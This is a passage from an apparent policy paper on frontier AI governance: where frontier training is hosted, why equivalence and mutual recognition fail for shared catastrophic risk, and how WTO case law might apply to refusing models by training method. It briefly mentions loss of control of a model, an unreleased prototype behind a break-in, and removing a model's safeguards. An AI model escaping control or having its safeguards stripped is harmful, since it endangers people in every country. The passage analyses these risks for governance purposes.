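The Chinese figures are uncertain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its count of Chinese clusters as a lower bound, because little information is public. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled American chips provided about a third of China's compute by the end of 2025, but its estimates of the smuggled total range from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents (the computing power of that many Nvidia H100 chips).

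Even so, such errors are too small to explain the gap between the largest sites. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, probably one of China's largest, has the computing power of 81,000 H100s. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much. If both sites used their chips equally well, a training run the size of Grok 4's would take about four months at the Chinese site and nine days at Colossus 2. So one Chinese site could probably repeat a leading American run of 2025, but an American developer could do many such runs in the same time, or a much bigger one.

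Counts of host countries are much higher when researchers ask only whether a country has suitable chips. Deloitte cites an Oxford Internet Institute finding that 34 countries host AI compute that the public can rent, and that 24 of these have chips good enough for training. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* and The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded* report Oxford's total as 33 and 32, respectively. These counts are useful for studying how states can govern AI through the chips on their territory, as Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins do in *Compute North vs. Compute South*. But a country with a few thousand good chips can train a model without being able to train a frontier one.

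Most countries on the Oxford list are far from the frontier. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) finds that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together seem to have less computing power than a single Amazon site in Indiana that serves Anthropic. Australia, Italy and South Korea have no publicly known major AI site in operation. Australia and France plan gigawatt-scale sites, but these will at best match what the leaders built years earlier.

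So two is a fair count of the countries that can host frontier training today. The count could rise to a handful if the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and a few others finish what they are building.

### One model, several governments

A developer may train a model outside its home country, and a third party may own the data centre. Epoch AI lists Stargate UAE, a project in Abu Dhabi that the Emirati company G42 is building for OpenAI to use. If OpenAI trained a model there, Emirati officials could inspect the building or cut off its power. American officials could give orders to OpenAI and refuse export licences for more chips. G42 would have built the site but wouldn't design the model or decide when to release it.

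Such splits are common. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers don't own the chips they use. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own 71% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI, and some of it is abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* examined 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operate 48% of them, measured by investment. Liu and Turobov's *AI supply chain country report* (2026) found the same mismatch across the AI industry. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the supply chain, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam hosts four activities, including the assembly and testing of chips, while its own companies hold one position. Liu and Turobov warn that neither hosting an activity nor being home to the company behind it gives a government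 control by itself.

American influence therefore reaches well beyond American territory, and a minimum standard could use that influence. If the standard bound only host countries, OpenAI could avoid it by training in a country that hadn't joined. If it also bound the developer's home country, OpenAI would also have to move its headquarters to avoid it.

### What a small group makes easier

Trusting one partner is easier than trusting many, as in the laboratory game with numbers from 1 to 7. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international body to certify countries' oversight of AI, and suggests that a small group of states might have to start and let others join later.

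Inspectors would also have fewer places to watch, and frontier sites are hard to hide. Cottier and Bye estimated Horinger's capacity by counting the rooftop cooling units in satellite images. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes almost every leading AI chip. A new host's purchases should therefore show up in trade records. Even smuggling leaves traces in those records. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports.

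An inspector can't tell from any of this what the chips are doing. Cottier and Bye's estimate for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, and satellite images don't show whether chips are training a model or running a chatbot for customers. Records inside the data centre would help. Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, points out that cloud companies already log and bill chip use by the hour, though he expects some developers to split up their work to stay under any limit. So a small number of sites makes checking feasible only if the host government lets somebody see the records.

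The other advantage is that inaction by most governments doesn't add to the danger, at least for now. Bolivia could have no AI law without changing the chance of an accident in frontier training, because nobody can do such training there, so its risk in the probability formula for several hosts is zero. Negotiators don't have to wait for Bolivia, as they would if they were trying to eradicate a disease.

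### Two rivals, each with a veto

With only two main hosts, an agreement fails if either refuses. The United States restricts China's access to chips partly to stay ahead, so Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that any limit on the size of training runs was meant to preserve the American lead. American officials could just as reasonably fear that a pause would let China catch up. If China refused to join, adding countries such as Finland and Canada wouldn't make up for its absence.

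The United States also can't solve the problem by shutting China out. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, but China can concentrate the compute it has. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the Chinese delivery company Meituan that it trained a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. If the claim is true, tighter export controls would slow Chinese training but wouldn't stop it.

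China is now writing its own export controls. On 16 October 2026 it proposed restrictions on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model on computers abroad, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology that is already public is exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

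The commerce ministry lists preventing misuse as one aim, and the draft shows that Beijing is willing to impose legal duties on its developers. But the draft regulates what leaves China, and a training accident would start inside the country. The draft is also most lenient toward open-source releases, which are the hardest to take back. It is therefore a weak safety measure, although the licensing offices it requires might one day support a stronger one.

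### Would strict rules drive training elsewhere?

If the United States and China agreed on strict rules, a developer might move its training to a third country. How likely this is depends on how burdensome the rules are, and above all on how much they delay projects. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy built a financial model of data centres and found that a year's delay would cost a 100-megawatt American site more than $500 million, over 5% of its total value. Doubling the site's electricity price would cost less. The United States and the UAE top their ranking of countries because projects there move fastest, but with a one-year delay the United States would fall to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India.

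If the loss is proportional to the delay, a one-month delay costs about $40 million, or under half a percent of the site's value. That probably overstates the cost of a safety review, because the owner could use the chips to serve customers while a training run waited for approval. The developer would still lose time against its rivals, which isn't included in the financial model. A duty to secure the weights or contain tests seems unlikely to make anyone move, but a licence that took a year to get might.

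A country would also need more than loose rules to attract a developer. Lokshin (2026), in *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, modelled the trade in AI compute among 85 countries. The cost of producing compute differs by only 12–20% between countries, because chips make up most of it and are priced about the same everywhere. Modest worries about a country's regulation, financing or trustworthiness can therefore cancel the advantage of cheap power. A developer that spends billions on a site wants enforceable contracts and stable laws, and few countries offer these along with loose rules.

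Because costs vary so little between possible hosts, however, a company choosing between two equally trustworthy countries could pick the one with slightly looser rules. That is a good reason to bring likely hosts such as the UAE, Finland and Canada into an agreement before they have an industry to defend. Home-country rules and chip export licences would also make it harder for companies to leave a strict country, since an American company in Abu Dhabi still needs American permission for its chips.

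### Running a model takes far less than training one

Training at the frontier gets more expensive every year, but reaching any given level of ability gets cheaper. A follower can skip most of the experiments that the leader paid for, and can use distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's answers. It can also use better training data. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, a model nearly 90 times smaller than Grok 4, gets comparable results on several benchmarks through careful data selection. This shows that a small developer can compete on particular tasks, though it doesn't make the model as capable as Grok 4 in general.

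Epoch AI expects the number of large models to grow quickly as well. The first known model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, appeared in February 2025. On current trends, there would be about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. All of them could still come from American and Chinese developers, so the number of host countries might not grow, but inspectors would have many more training runs to check.

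Anyone who downloads a model's weights can skip the training. The best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the leading closed ones by some months, but Western companies also publish competing models. The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026) reports that the French company released the model in October 2026. Amazon released the open-weight model Ergo on 1 December. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), Ergo passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's coding test, against 85% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, at a tenth of the cost. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two other coding tests.

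Running such a model takes very little hardware. At one byte per parameter, Large 4 takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 chip holds 80, so two ordinary eight-chip servers could run a model of that size. Dozens of countries have that many chips, and people elsewhere can rent them over the internet. Modifying a model, for example to remove its safeguards, takes more work than running it but far less than training it. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, also finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023.

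A model some months behind the best can already do damage. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked backwards from fixes that the developers had made but users had not yet received. An attacker could do the same from any country with an internet connection, whatever rules China and the United States had agreed on for training.

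The value of a lag of some months depends on the danger. Some dangers arise mainly with the newest models. If people lose control of a model because it is stronger than any they have handled before, the accident will probably happen in one of the few host countries, and rules there cover most of the risk. Other dangers depend on a fixed level of ability, such as the ability to guide someone through making a virus. Once a frontier model reaches that level, open-weight models may follow within a year, and the number of countries where someone could misuse one would then rise from two to nearly all. The host countries' rules are still valuable because they give people time to prepare vaccines or repair software, but they can't keep the ability scarce for long.

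Host governments could get more time by controlling the release of model weights, since nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. That would already take more than two countries, because France would have to take part on account of Mistral, even though it has no data centre to match the American ones. Developers also have commercial reasons to publish their weights. Amazon presents Ergo as an American alternative to Chinese models, so American and Chinese developers now each have a reason to publish because the other does.

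## What does equivalence fail to secure when the risk is shared?

An importing country decides whether to admit a foreign product by asking whether the other country's rules are equivalent to its own. When the risk is shared, that decision does little to protect the importer, because much of the danger from an unsafe frontier model arises where its developer trains and runs it. Even an importer that applies the test carefully and refuses the model can remain almost as exposed as before.

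### One importer, two refusals

Suppose Country A buys a million fan heaters a year from Country C, and one in 100,000 starts a fatal fire, so each year's imports cause ten fatal fires. A's regulators find that C doesn't require a cut-out switch, decide that C's rules are not equivalent to A's, and block the heaters at the port. Once people in A have thrown out their old heaters from C, the number of fatal fires they cause falls to nearly zero, though travellers may still bring a few heaters home.

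Next, a developer in C offers A a frontier model that A's regulators also judge unsafe. Suppose the model has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe that reaches every country. The breakdown below uses invented numbers and simply adds the risks because they are small.

| Where the catastrophe starts | Before A refuses | After A refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves steal the weights in C | 0.5% | 0.5% |
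| An accident in training or testing in C | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Loss of control while C's developer uses the model itself | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Misuse by customers outside A | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Misuse by customers in A | 0.2% | Almost zero |
| Total | 2.0% | About 1.8% |

A has removed a tenth of the risk. It has also cost C's developer some revenue, which might persuade the developer to fix the model for everyone. But the developer might instead give up A's market, or make up the loss by spending less on safety.

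The proportions could be very different. Even if misuse made up nearly all of the risk, A's refusal would do little to reduce it, because customers everywhere else would remain and A has only a small share of the world's potential terrorists. Accepting C's rules would matter just as little, since it would add back only the 0.2 points.

All four assumptions behind importer protection hold for the heater. They also hold for a biased hiring program, even one built on C's model, and equivalence works just as well there. Three of them mostly fail for the model's catastrophic risks. The harm can spread beyond the places where people use the model, refusing to import the model removes little of that harm, and a mistaken acceptance endangers people in countries that had no say in the decision.

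The assumption that inspectors can find the danger partly holds for AI. They can test a model for dangerous abilities and examine its developer's controls, but the results are less reliable than those from a product safety test such as boiling a kettle dry. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, published on the OECD's AI policy site, reports an emerging consensus that today's evaluations fall short.

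Foreign inspectors may also need the host government's goodwill. The Trump administration asked American developers not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute before release, but reversed that decision in October, according to a Telegraph story reported in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). A heater importer doesn't need that goodwill, because it can buy a heater and take it apart.

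### Countries and models outside the deal

Recognition gives a country a reason to improve its rules only if that country wants something in return. A heater manufacturer in C wants to sell in A without paying for a second set of tests, so C's government has a reason to adopt rules that A will accept. A government that funds a frontier model for its own army or civil service has no such reason, and neither does a developer that can earn enough at home.

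The European Union's arrangements show the limits of equivalence. Under Article 39 of the EU AI Act, a testing body in another country can assess AI systems for the European market if that country has an agreement with the EU. But Article 39 requires nothing of a country that doesn't want an agreement, and the assessments cover certain high-risk systems, not the frontier models underneath them.

Recognition among willing countries would not reach the main hosts of frontier training either. The initiative led by Finland and Norway also calls for common standards and mandatory testing of frontier models before release. The leaders of Germany, Canada and Singapore signed it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*), but the United States and China did not. Even if all the signatories recognised one another's rules, nearly all frontier training would still take place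 outside the group.

Even a host that wants recognition can leave some of its models unregulated. A's regulators compare the rules for the models that C's developers want to sell in A. C could have excellent rules for those models and none for a prototype that its developer doesn't release, like the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.

The gap can also exist between versions of a single model. A developer might sell A a version that refuses to write malware while its own engineers use one that doesn't. A could correctly find that the exported version is as safe as its rules require, but that finding would not cover the engineers' version, which thieves would probably prefer to steal.

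### What third countries are left with

Two governments can each make a sensible decision for their own residents and together leave everyone else in danger. Suppose a model traded between countries A and B carries an expected worldwide loss of €100 billion (the possible damage multiplied by its probability). A would bear 2% of any damage and B 3%. An extra safeguard would cost the two countries €4 billion and halve the expected loss.

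The safeguard would save the world €50 billion, including €1 billion for A and €1.5 billion for B. Even if they combined their gains, they would be spending €4 billion to save €2.5 billion. So each accepts the other's rules without the safeguard. The other €47.5 billion would have gone to countries that took no part in the decision.

Third countries whose residents would share the harm have no obvious way to object. The equivalence provisions in the two WTO agreements concern an importing member and an exporting member, and neither provision gives a third country a role. That would be reasonable for heaters, because a third country can make its own decision about them.

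An honest mistake spreads in the same way. If A wrongly accepts C's heater rules, fires in A soon reveal the error and A can order a recall. If A wrongly accepts C's rules for frontier models, it gives an unsafe model more customers and its developer more money to train the next one. People in other countries share the danger, and they may learn of the mistake only after irreversible harm. A also has less reason to be careful, since its residents get the full benefit of using the model but bear only a small part of the risk.

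Recognition can make mistakes more likely to go unnoticed. Suppose each regulator has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If three regulators test the model independently, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If two of them rely on the third, the chance is 20%. In practice, the difference would be smaller because regulators use similar tests and would often miss the same flaws. But some of the duplicate testing that trade negotiators try to remove is useful because it can catch flaws that another regulator missed.

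### Why "as protective as ours" is the wrong comparison

Equivalence compares a foreign rule with the importer's own level of protection. That level is a good benchmark only if it accounts for everyone who might be harmed, which product-safety law has generally had no reason to do.

For example, the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* largely exempts consumer products made for export from American consumer product safety law. The exemption ends if the product safety commission finds that exporting a product creates an unreasonable risk of injury "to consumers within the United States". The law still gives importing countries some protection. An exporter must normally give the commission 30 days' notice before shipping a product that breaks an American safety rule, and the commission must promptly tell the importing country. Since 2008 the commission has also been able to block such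 a shipment unless the importing country agrees to accept it.

The arrangement is sensible for heaters because the foreign government can refuse the sale. When the risk is shared, a warning before the sale doesn't give that government a way to protect its residents, because refusing the sale would not make them safe. If A set its level for frontier models by counting only victims in A, C could match that level exactly and still leave most of the expected harm in place.

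*A Comparative Institutional Analysis of Agreements on Product Standards* (Costinot, 2008) presents a trade model that shows how the importer's error changes when harm spreads. In the model, two countries each have one manufacturer that sells in both. A dirty product is cheaper to make than a clean one, but it pollutes the country where people use it. Governments can choose between two rules. Under national treatment, the importing country sets one standard for foreign and domestic products alike. Under mutual recognition, each manufacturer follows its own government's standard wherever it sells.

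Costinot finds that national treatment makes standards too strict, because the importer ignores the foreign manufacturer's lost profits. Mutual recognition makes them too lax, because each government wants to keep its own manufacturer's costs low and ignores the pollution from its exports.

Suppose the clean version costs €10 more to make, and the values buyers place on the product are spread evenly from zero to €100. The table gives the harm per dirty item above which governments would require the clean version. The last column extends Costinot's model to pollution that harms both countries equally, wherever people use the product.

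| | Harm stays in the country of use | Harm falls equally on both countries |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the two countries together | €12.67 | €12.67 |
| National treatment | €9.50 | €19.00 |
| Mutual recognition | €29.85 | €29.85 |

An importer that sets its own standard is slightly too strict when the harm is local but too lax when the harm is shared, because it then counts only half of the harm. It admits dirty products that do €15 of harm each, although the two countries together would be better off requiring the clean version. The figure for mutual recognition doesn't change, because each government now bears half the harm from its manufacturer's exports but escapes half the harm from sales at home.

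Under equivalence, the importer still sets the level of protection, so the row for national treatment applies. A foreign rule that matches the importer's €19 counts as equivalent but is still too weak. The model also makes equivalence look better than it is, because all the harm in the model comes from products that somebody sells and none comes from the factory.

Governments already describe the danger more broadly than they do in their product rules. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) calls the risks of frontier models "inherently global". A country that accepts that description can't reasonably set its level of protection by considering only the risk to its own residents.

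### What recognition does well

Equivalence is still worth keeping despite these limits, because it saves specialists' time. Suppose a thorough evaluation of a frontier model takes ten specialists two months. If 30 countries each did their own, they would need 600 person-months, and few governments have ten such specialists. If five countries each did an evaluation and the others relied on them, the total would fall to 100 person-months, and the model would still have five separate evaluations.

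Equivalence saves regulators work, which is even more useful when it covers ordinary products. A regulator that accepts Brazilian tests of hiring programs can move staff to the models that might harm everyone, a serious advantage for an evaluation unit as small as the EU's. This would probably reduce catastrophic risk more than accepting foreign tests of frontier models would.

Economic theory also supports recognition in some cases. In a model by Grossman, McCalman and Staiger, mutual recognition can give an efficient result when using a product harms nobody except perhaps its buyer, but national treatment alone does not. They worry about protectionism, which is a problem for safety rules too. A government could call a foreign chatbot dangerous simply because a local company makes a competing one.

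In *Toward international cooperation on foundational AI models*, Meltzer (2023) argues that trade agreements should include recognition of AI audits and conformity assessments. His table of proposed commitments lists recognition as a remedy for discrimination and for results that nobody can explain, but not under security. This placement is roughly right, though Meltzer doesn't present the table as a division between local and shared harms.

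Cooperation on testing also spreads methods. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) covers sharing good practice in evaluation, exploring coordinated evaluations and working together on technical standards. The Australian Government has a similar memorandum with Britain. The UK AI Security Institute describes work by an international network of such institutes to make test results comparable, including work on the settings evaluators use when they run a model. These arrangements cover sharing methods rather than accepting each other's conclusions, but regulators can hardly trust a foreign conclusion until they know how the tests work.

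Shared tests could then become a common standard without a treaty. *Towards Adaptive AI Governance* (2025) proposes that AI systems certified in one region could operate in another if they meet a shared safety baseline. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* combines mutual recognition of core safety standards with "governance passports", auditable records of how developers train, test and monitor their models. If every large market required the same passport, developers would have little reason to keep different records for each.

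This seems the best argument for equivalence, and it is a good one for developers that export. But the same article warns that developers may move to less restrictive countries when audits become too burdensome, and a passport for market access wouldn't apply to a model that its developer never sells.

### Could a better equivalence decision close the gap?

A reformed decision would have to cover exporting country C's whole system for overseeing frontier AI, including whether C's rules apply to models that are not exported, how C's developers secure and contain models before release, and whether C counts victims in third countries. It would also require evidence that C enforces its rules. Applying these criteria to California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act shows how demanding the criteria are.

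| | SB 53 | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Does it cover models that nobody sells? | Yes | Unsettled |
| Does it cover security and internal use before release? | Yes, but large developers write their own safety frameworks | Yes for models sold in Europe, otherwise unsettled |
| Does it count victims abroad? | Yes, its definition of catastrophic risk has no territorial limit | Not expressly, since it defines systemic risk by effects on the Union market |
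| Can officials check what developers report? | The law requires no independent checks | The Commission can evaluate models |

Neither law would clearly pass. SB 53 has the wider reach, but it sets no maximum level of risk that another government could compare with its own. The EU would also have to amend its own law before it could credibly reject foreign rules for not covering unsold models, because it is unclear whether EU law covers them.

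SB 53 has its own equivalence clause, limited to federal rules on incident reporting. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), state officials may accept federal rules that are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's. The federal rules must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, and officials must withdraw their acceptance if the rules stop qualifying. A developer that chooses to follow the federal rules and then breaks them also violates California's law. The clause shows that a government can compare rules against a benchmark that doesn't depend on where the victims live.

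Countries that distrust each other would need more than a comparison on paper. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that verification can let countries pursue shared commitments with more confidence that others are keeping theirs. An importer of heaters can test samples of what arrives, but an importer of models would need evidence from data centres and laboratories in C, including those working on models it will never receive. C would have good reason to hesitate, because that evidence could reveal trade secrets or military work.

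In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack would cut countries off from valuable trade if they fail certification by an international body. A common benchmark would then replace each importer's own, and third countries could help set it. But the regime excludes AI that states build for military or intelligence purposes, so it would not cover some of the models that never reach a market.

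The reformed decision would resemble equivalence in one respect, because countries could reach the required level by different means. One might license every large training run while another stationed inspectors at its developers' sites. In most other respects it would be a different institution. Ordinary equivalence compares product rules with the importer's own level of protection, and a dissatisfied importer can protect itself by refusing the product. The reformed decision would compare a country's entire oversight with a minimum standard meant to protect everyone. Refusal would mainly be a way for A to put pressure on C, and it would work only if C valued access to A's market more than its freedom to train models as it liked.

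## Does trade law let a country refuse a model because of how it was trained?

Trade law probably lets a country refuse a model because of how it was trained, provided that the country holds its own developers to the same rule and can show that the rule reduces the danger. No WTO panel has ruled on a frontier model, so lawyers must reason from disputes over tuna, shrimp, seals and palm oil. Those disputes are relevant because a refusal helps mainly if it makes the developer change how it trains and stores its models, and trade lawyers have argued for decades about whether a country may use access to its market to change what producers do abroad.

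### Methods that leave a trace

A production-method rule makes the sale of a product conditional on how it was made. Trade lawyers call it a PPM measure, for "processes and production methods", and ask whether the method changes the product. A slaughterhouse that doesn't clean its knives produces contaminated chicken, and a laboratory can find the bacteria. A rule requiring clean knives is easy to defend because it protects the people who eat the chicken. Catching tuna in a way that kills dolphins doesn't change the tuna, so a rule against it protects something outside the product, and often outside the importing country.

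Conditions on AI developers fall on both sides of this line.

| Condition on the developer | Does it leave a trace in the model on sale? |
|---|---|
| Protect the training data from tampering | Yes, since poisoned data can change how the model behaves |
| Test for dangerous abilities during training and correct them | Partly. Corrections change the model, but a test that finds nothing does not |
| Contain the tests | No |
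| Store the weights securely | No, unless an intruder alters them |
| Limit what staff let the model do inside the company | No |

The last three conditions address much of the danger that remains when a country refuses a model. Like rules against catching tuna in ways that harm dolphins, they concern harm that can't be detected in the product itself. If thieves copy a model's weights, for example, the original doesn't change, so an inspector who examines the version on sale can't discover the theft.

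A country may also set a condition on conduct unrelated to how the developer made the product. For example, it might refuse a developer's chatbot because the company's engineers ran an unrelated prototype without supervision, which is like refusing a fishing company's dolphin-safe tuna because its other boats kill dolphins. Such a condition would be harder to defend than one about the chatbot's own training, but only a condition of this kind would cover an unreleased prototype like the one behind most of the Hugging Face break-in.

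### From family allowances to palm oil

The main WTO treaty on goods is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which dates from 1947. Under Article I, a member that gives an advantage to one country's products must give it to all members' products. Article III requires members to treat imports no worse than like domestic products, and Article XI forbids import bans and quotas. Article XX contains the exceptions, including those for measures "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health" and for conserving natural resources that can run out. The article's opening clause, which lawyers call the chapeau, adds that a member may not use an exception to discriminate arbitrarily between countries or to disguise a restriction on trade.

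The earliest of the leading cases concerned family allowances rather than safety. Belgian employers had to pay into a fund for their workers' families. When Belgian public bodies bought foreign goods, they charged a 7.5% levy unless the exporting country had a similar scheme, with contributions at least 80% as high. GATT's *Report on Belgian Family Allowances* (1952) lists six countries that Belgium had exempted. Denmark was not among them, although it argued that its different welfare system cost its producers just as much. The panel found that Belgium had breached Article I, which required it to extend the exemption to every member unconditionally. It also found that Belgium had exempted one country that didn't fully meet its test. The panel added that the law rested on a concept "difficult to reconcile with the spirit" of the agreement. Belgium had not invoked Article XX, so the panel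 didn't consider whether its exceptions could justify such a law.

In the eastern Pacific, fishermen find tuna by looking for the dolphins that swim above them, and surround both with a net. The United States let its own fleet kill or injure up to 20,500 dolphins a year there. It banned tuna from countries whose boats killed, on average, more than 1.25 times as many dolphins per cast of the net as American boats did. Mexico complained, and a GATT panel sided with it in *United States – Restrictions on Imports of Tuna* (1991). The panel reasoned that rules about fishing methods don't apply to tuna "as such", so Article III didn't cover the ban and Article XI prohibited it.

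The panel read the exception for life and health as protecting only life within the importer's own jurisdiction, so the exception didn't justify the ban. Under a broader reading, the panel feared, each country could dictate policies to the rest, and only countries with identical rules could count on being able to trade. The panel also thought the ban unnecessary, because the United States hadn't shown that it had exhausted other options, such as a treaty. The limit also depended on how many dolphins American boats killed in the same period, so Mexico could never know at a given moment whether it was complying.

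In 1994 a second GATT panel, in a case brought by the European Economic Community and the Netherlands, reached the same result for different reasons. It found no territorial limit in the exception for natural resources, and noted that GATT lets countries refuse the products of foreign prison labour. But the American bans covered all tuna from an offending country, even tuna caught without harming dolphins. The bans could therefore save dolphins only by forcing other governments to change their policies, and the panel held that Article XX didn't permit that.

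GATT's members never adopted either report, so neither was binding, but many lawyers came to treat the distinction between products and methods as law. Howse and Regan (2000), in *The Product/Process Distinction*, argue that this distinction has no basis in the treaty. Article III covers rules "affecting" the sale of products, and a ban on selling tuna from certain boats affects sales. They would instead separate rules based on a product's country of origin from rules based on how it was made. A ban on all Mexican tuna because of Mexico's laws discriminates by origin, so it needs an exception to be lawful. A ban on selling any tuna caught by encircling dolphins, wherever the boat comes from, may not breach the treaty.

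The WTO, founded in 1995, added an Appellate Body to hear appeals from panels, and this body soon took a different view from the tuna panels. The United States had banned shrimp from countries that didn't require nets that let sea turtles escape, and India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained. In 1998 the Appellate Body held that a country may, in principle, make access to its market depend on the exporter's policies, since Article XX would otherwise be nearly useless. It also accepted that the ban served to conserve turtles. But the United States lost on the chapeau, because it had demanded a programme practically identical to its own, regardless of local conditions, and hadn't seriously tried to negotiate with the complainants. The United States then agreed to accept programmes that were "comparable in effectiveness". Malaysia challenged the revised ban and lost, as Pruzin (2001)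 reported.

Mexico returned to the WTO over the American "dolphin safe" label. The TBT Agreement applied to this case because its definition of a technical regulation includes labelling requirements about production methods (Third World Network). In 2012 the Appellate Body found that the label discriminated because its conditions were stricter for the waters where Mexico mostly fished than for others. It did not object to the label's aim, which Mexico called coercive. Mexico proposed a regional scheme under which about as few dolphins would die, but the Appellate Body allowed the United States to try to prevent other harm to dolphins as well. The dispute lasted ten years, and Mexico lost its final appeal, according to Mexico News Daily's *Mexico loses 10-year battle with US over tuna labeling*.

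The European Union banned most seal products because many Europeans found the hunts cruel, but it allowed products from hunts by indigenous communities. In *EC–Seal Products* (2014), the Appellate Body accepted that the ban protected public morals, another ground in Article XX. The EU still lost on the chapeau, because hunters in Greenland could use the exemption much more easily than those in Canada. *Trade Commitments, Legitimate Regulation, and Extraterritoriality* (Vidigal and Donoghue, 2025) points out that the Appellate Body left open whether Article XX has a territorial limit, because neither side had raised the issue on appeal.

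Two panels came close to settling that question in 2024 and 2025. The EU had stopped counting fuel made from palm oil towards its renewable energy targets because growing oil palms leads to deforestation, which causes greenhouse gas emissions. Malaysia and Indonesia complained, and Indonesia argued that the EU was interfering with its right to regulate its own land. The panels agreed that most of the emissions would occur outside the EU but didn't think this ruled out an exception. They looked for a "sufficient nexus", or connection, between the EU and what it was trying to protect, and found one because climate change is "inherently global in nature", so emissions in Borneo also affect Europe. They also saw the scheme as regulating what Europeans buy rather than what Indonesians grow. But they faulted parts of how the EU had designed and run the scheme.

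Vidigal and Donoghue read the panels as concluding that any WTO member may restrict trade to address a global problem, as long as it doesn't discriminate. This reading fits frontier AI well, because a catastrophe could reach even a country that had imported nothing. That exposure gives the country a nexus to the problem, though it also means that refusing a model protects the country poorly.

Scientists agree about climate change far more than experts agree about AI catastrophe, so the comparison is imperfect. But in a 2001 dispute over asbestos, the Appellate Body said that a government may rely in good faith on a minority scientific view if it comes from qualified and respected sources.

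### Is a model a good or a service?

All of these cases were about goods. If a robot or a phone contains a model, the device is a good and GATT applies. But most customers of frontier models only send requests to the developer's computers, which looks much more like a service. Services come under a separate treaty, the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). *Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade*, in the *Journal of World Trade*, argues that classifying generative AI as goods in general is untenable, and analyses it as a service instead. Downloadable weights are harder to classify, because the customer receives a complete copy but nothing physical crosses a border.

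The choice matters because GATS is looser. A member has to open its market and treat foreign suppliers equally only in the sectors it has listed, and most of those lists date from the 1990s, before anyone sold access to language models. A government could argue that it made no commitments on frontier AI, but an exporter would reply that the model falls under an old heading such as computer services.

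GATS may also leave more room for production-method rules. Its rules against discrimination compare suppliers as well as services, and governments have long regulated how service suppliers run their businesses. Bank regulators, for example, set rules for reserves and security, although customers can't see either in their accounts. A rule about how a developer stores its model weights is more like those rules than like a rule about how tuna is caught.

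A model could come under both treaties if a company sells it online and also builds it into machines, so a careful government would write a rule that it could defend under either.

### From breach to exception

Suppose Country A requires every frontier model on its market, domestic or foreign, to come from a developer that secures its weights and contains its tests. A developer in Country C doesn't comply, so Country A refuses its model, and Country C complains to the WTO.

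C would first have to show a breach. If the model is a good, C could do this easily under the tuna panels' reasoning, because A has banned an import for reasons unrelated to the product itself. It would be hard under Howse and Regan's reasoning, because A treats every developer alike. No appeal has settled which reasoning is right. If the model is a service and A has listed the sector, C could cite a 2005 dispute in which the Appellate Body treated an American ban on online gambling as a quota of zero. A could answer that it has set a condition any developer can meet, rather than a ban.

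Marta Soprana's *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT* gives two reasons why the AI Act's prohibitions, such as the ban on social scoring (rating people by their behaviour), might conflict with WTO law. The prohibitions may restrict market access, and they may discriminate between "like" products or services. It isn't clear what makes two AI systems alike. A panel might consider two models alike because they do the same work for customers, even if only one of them is easy to steal.

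If C proves a breach, A needs an exception. Article XX of GATT and Article XIV of GATS both cover measures necessary to protect human life or health, and both have a chapeau. Preventing mass deaths plainly falls within their subject matter, so the dispute would be over whether A's measure is "necessary". The shrimp ban faced an easier test, since a conservation measure only has to relate to its goal.

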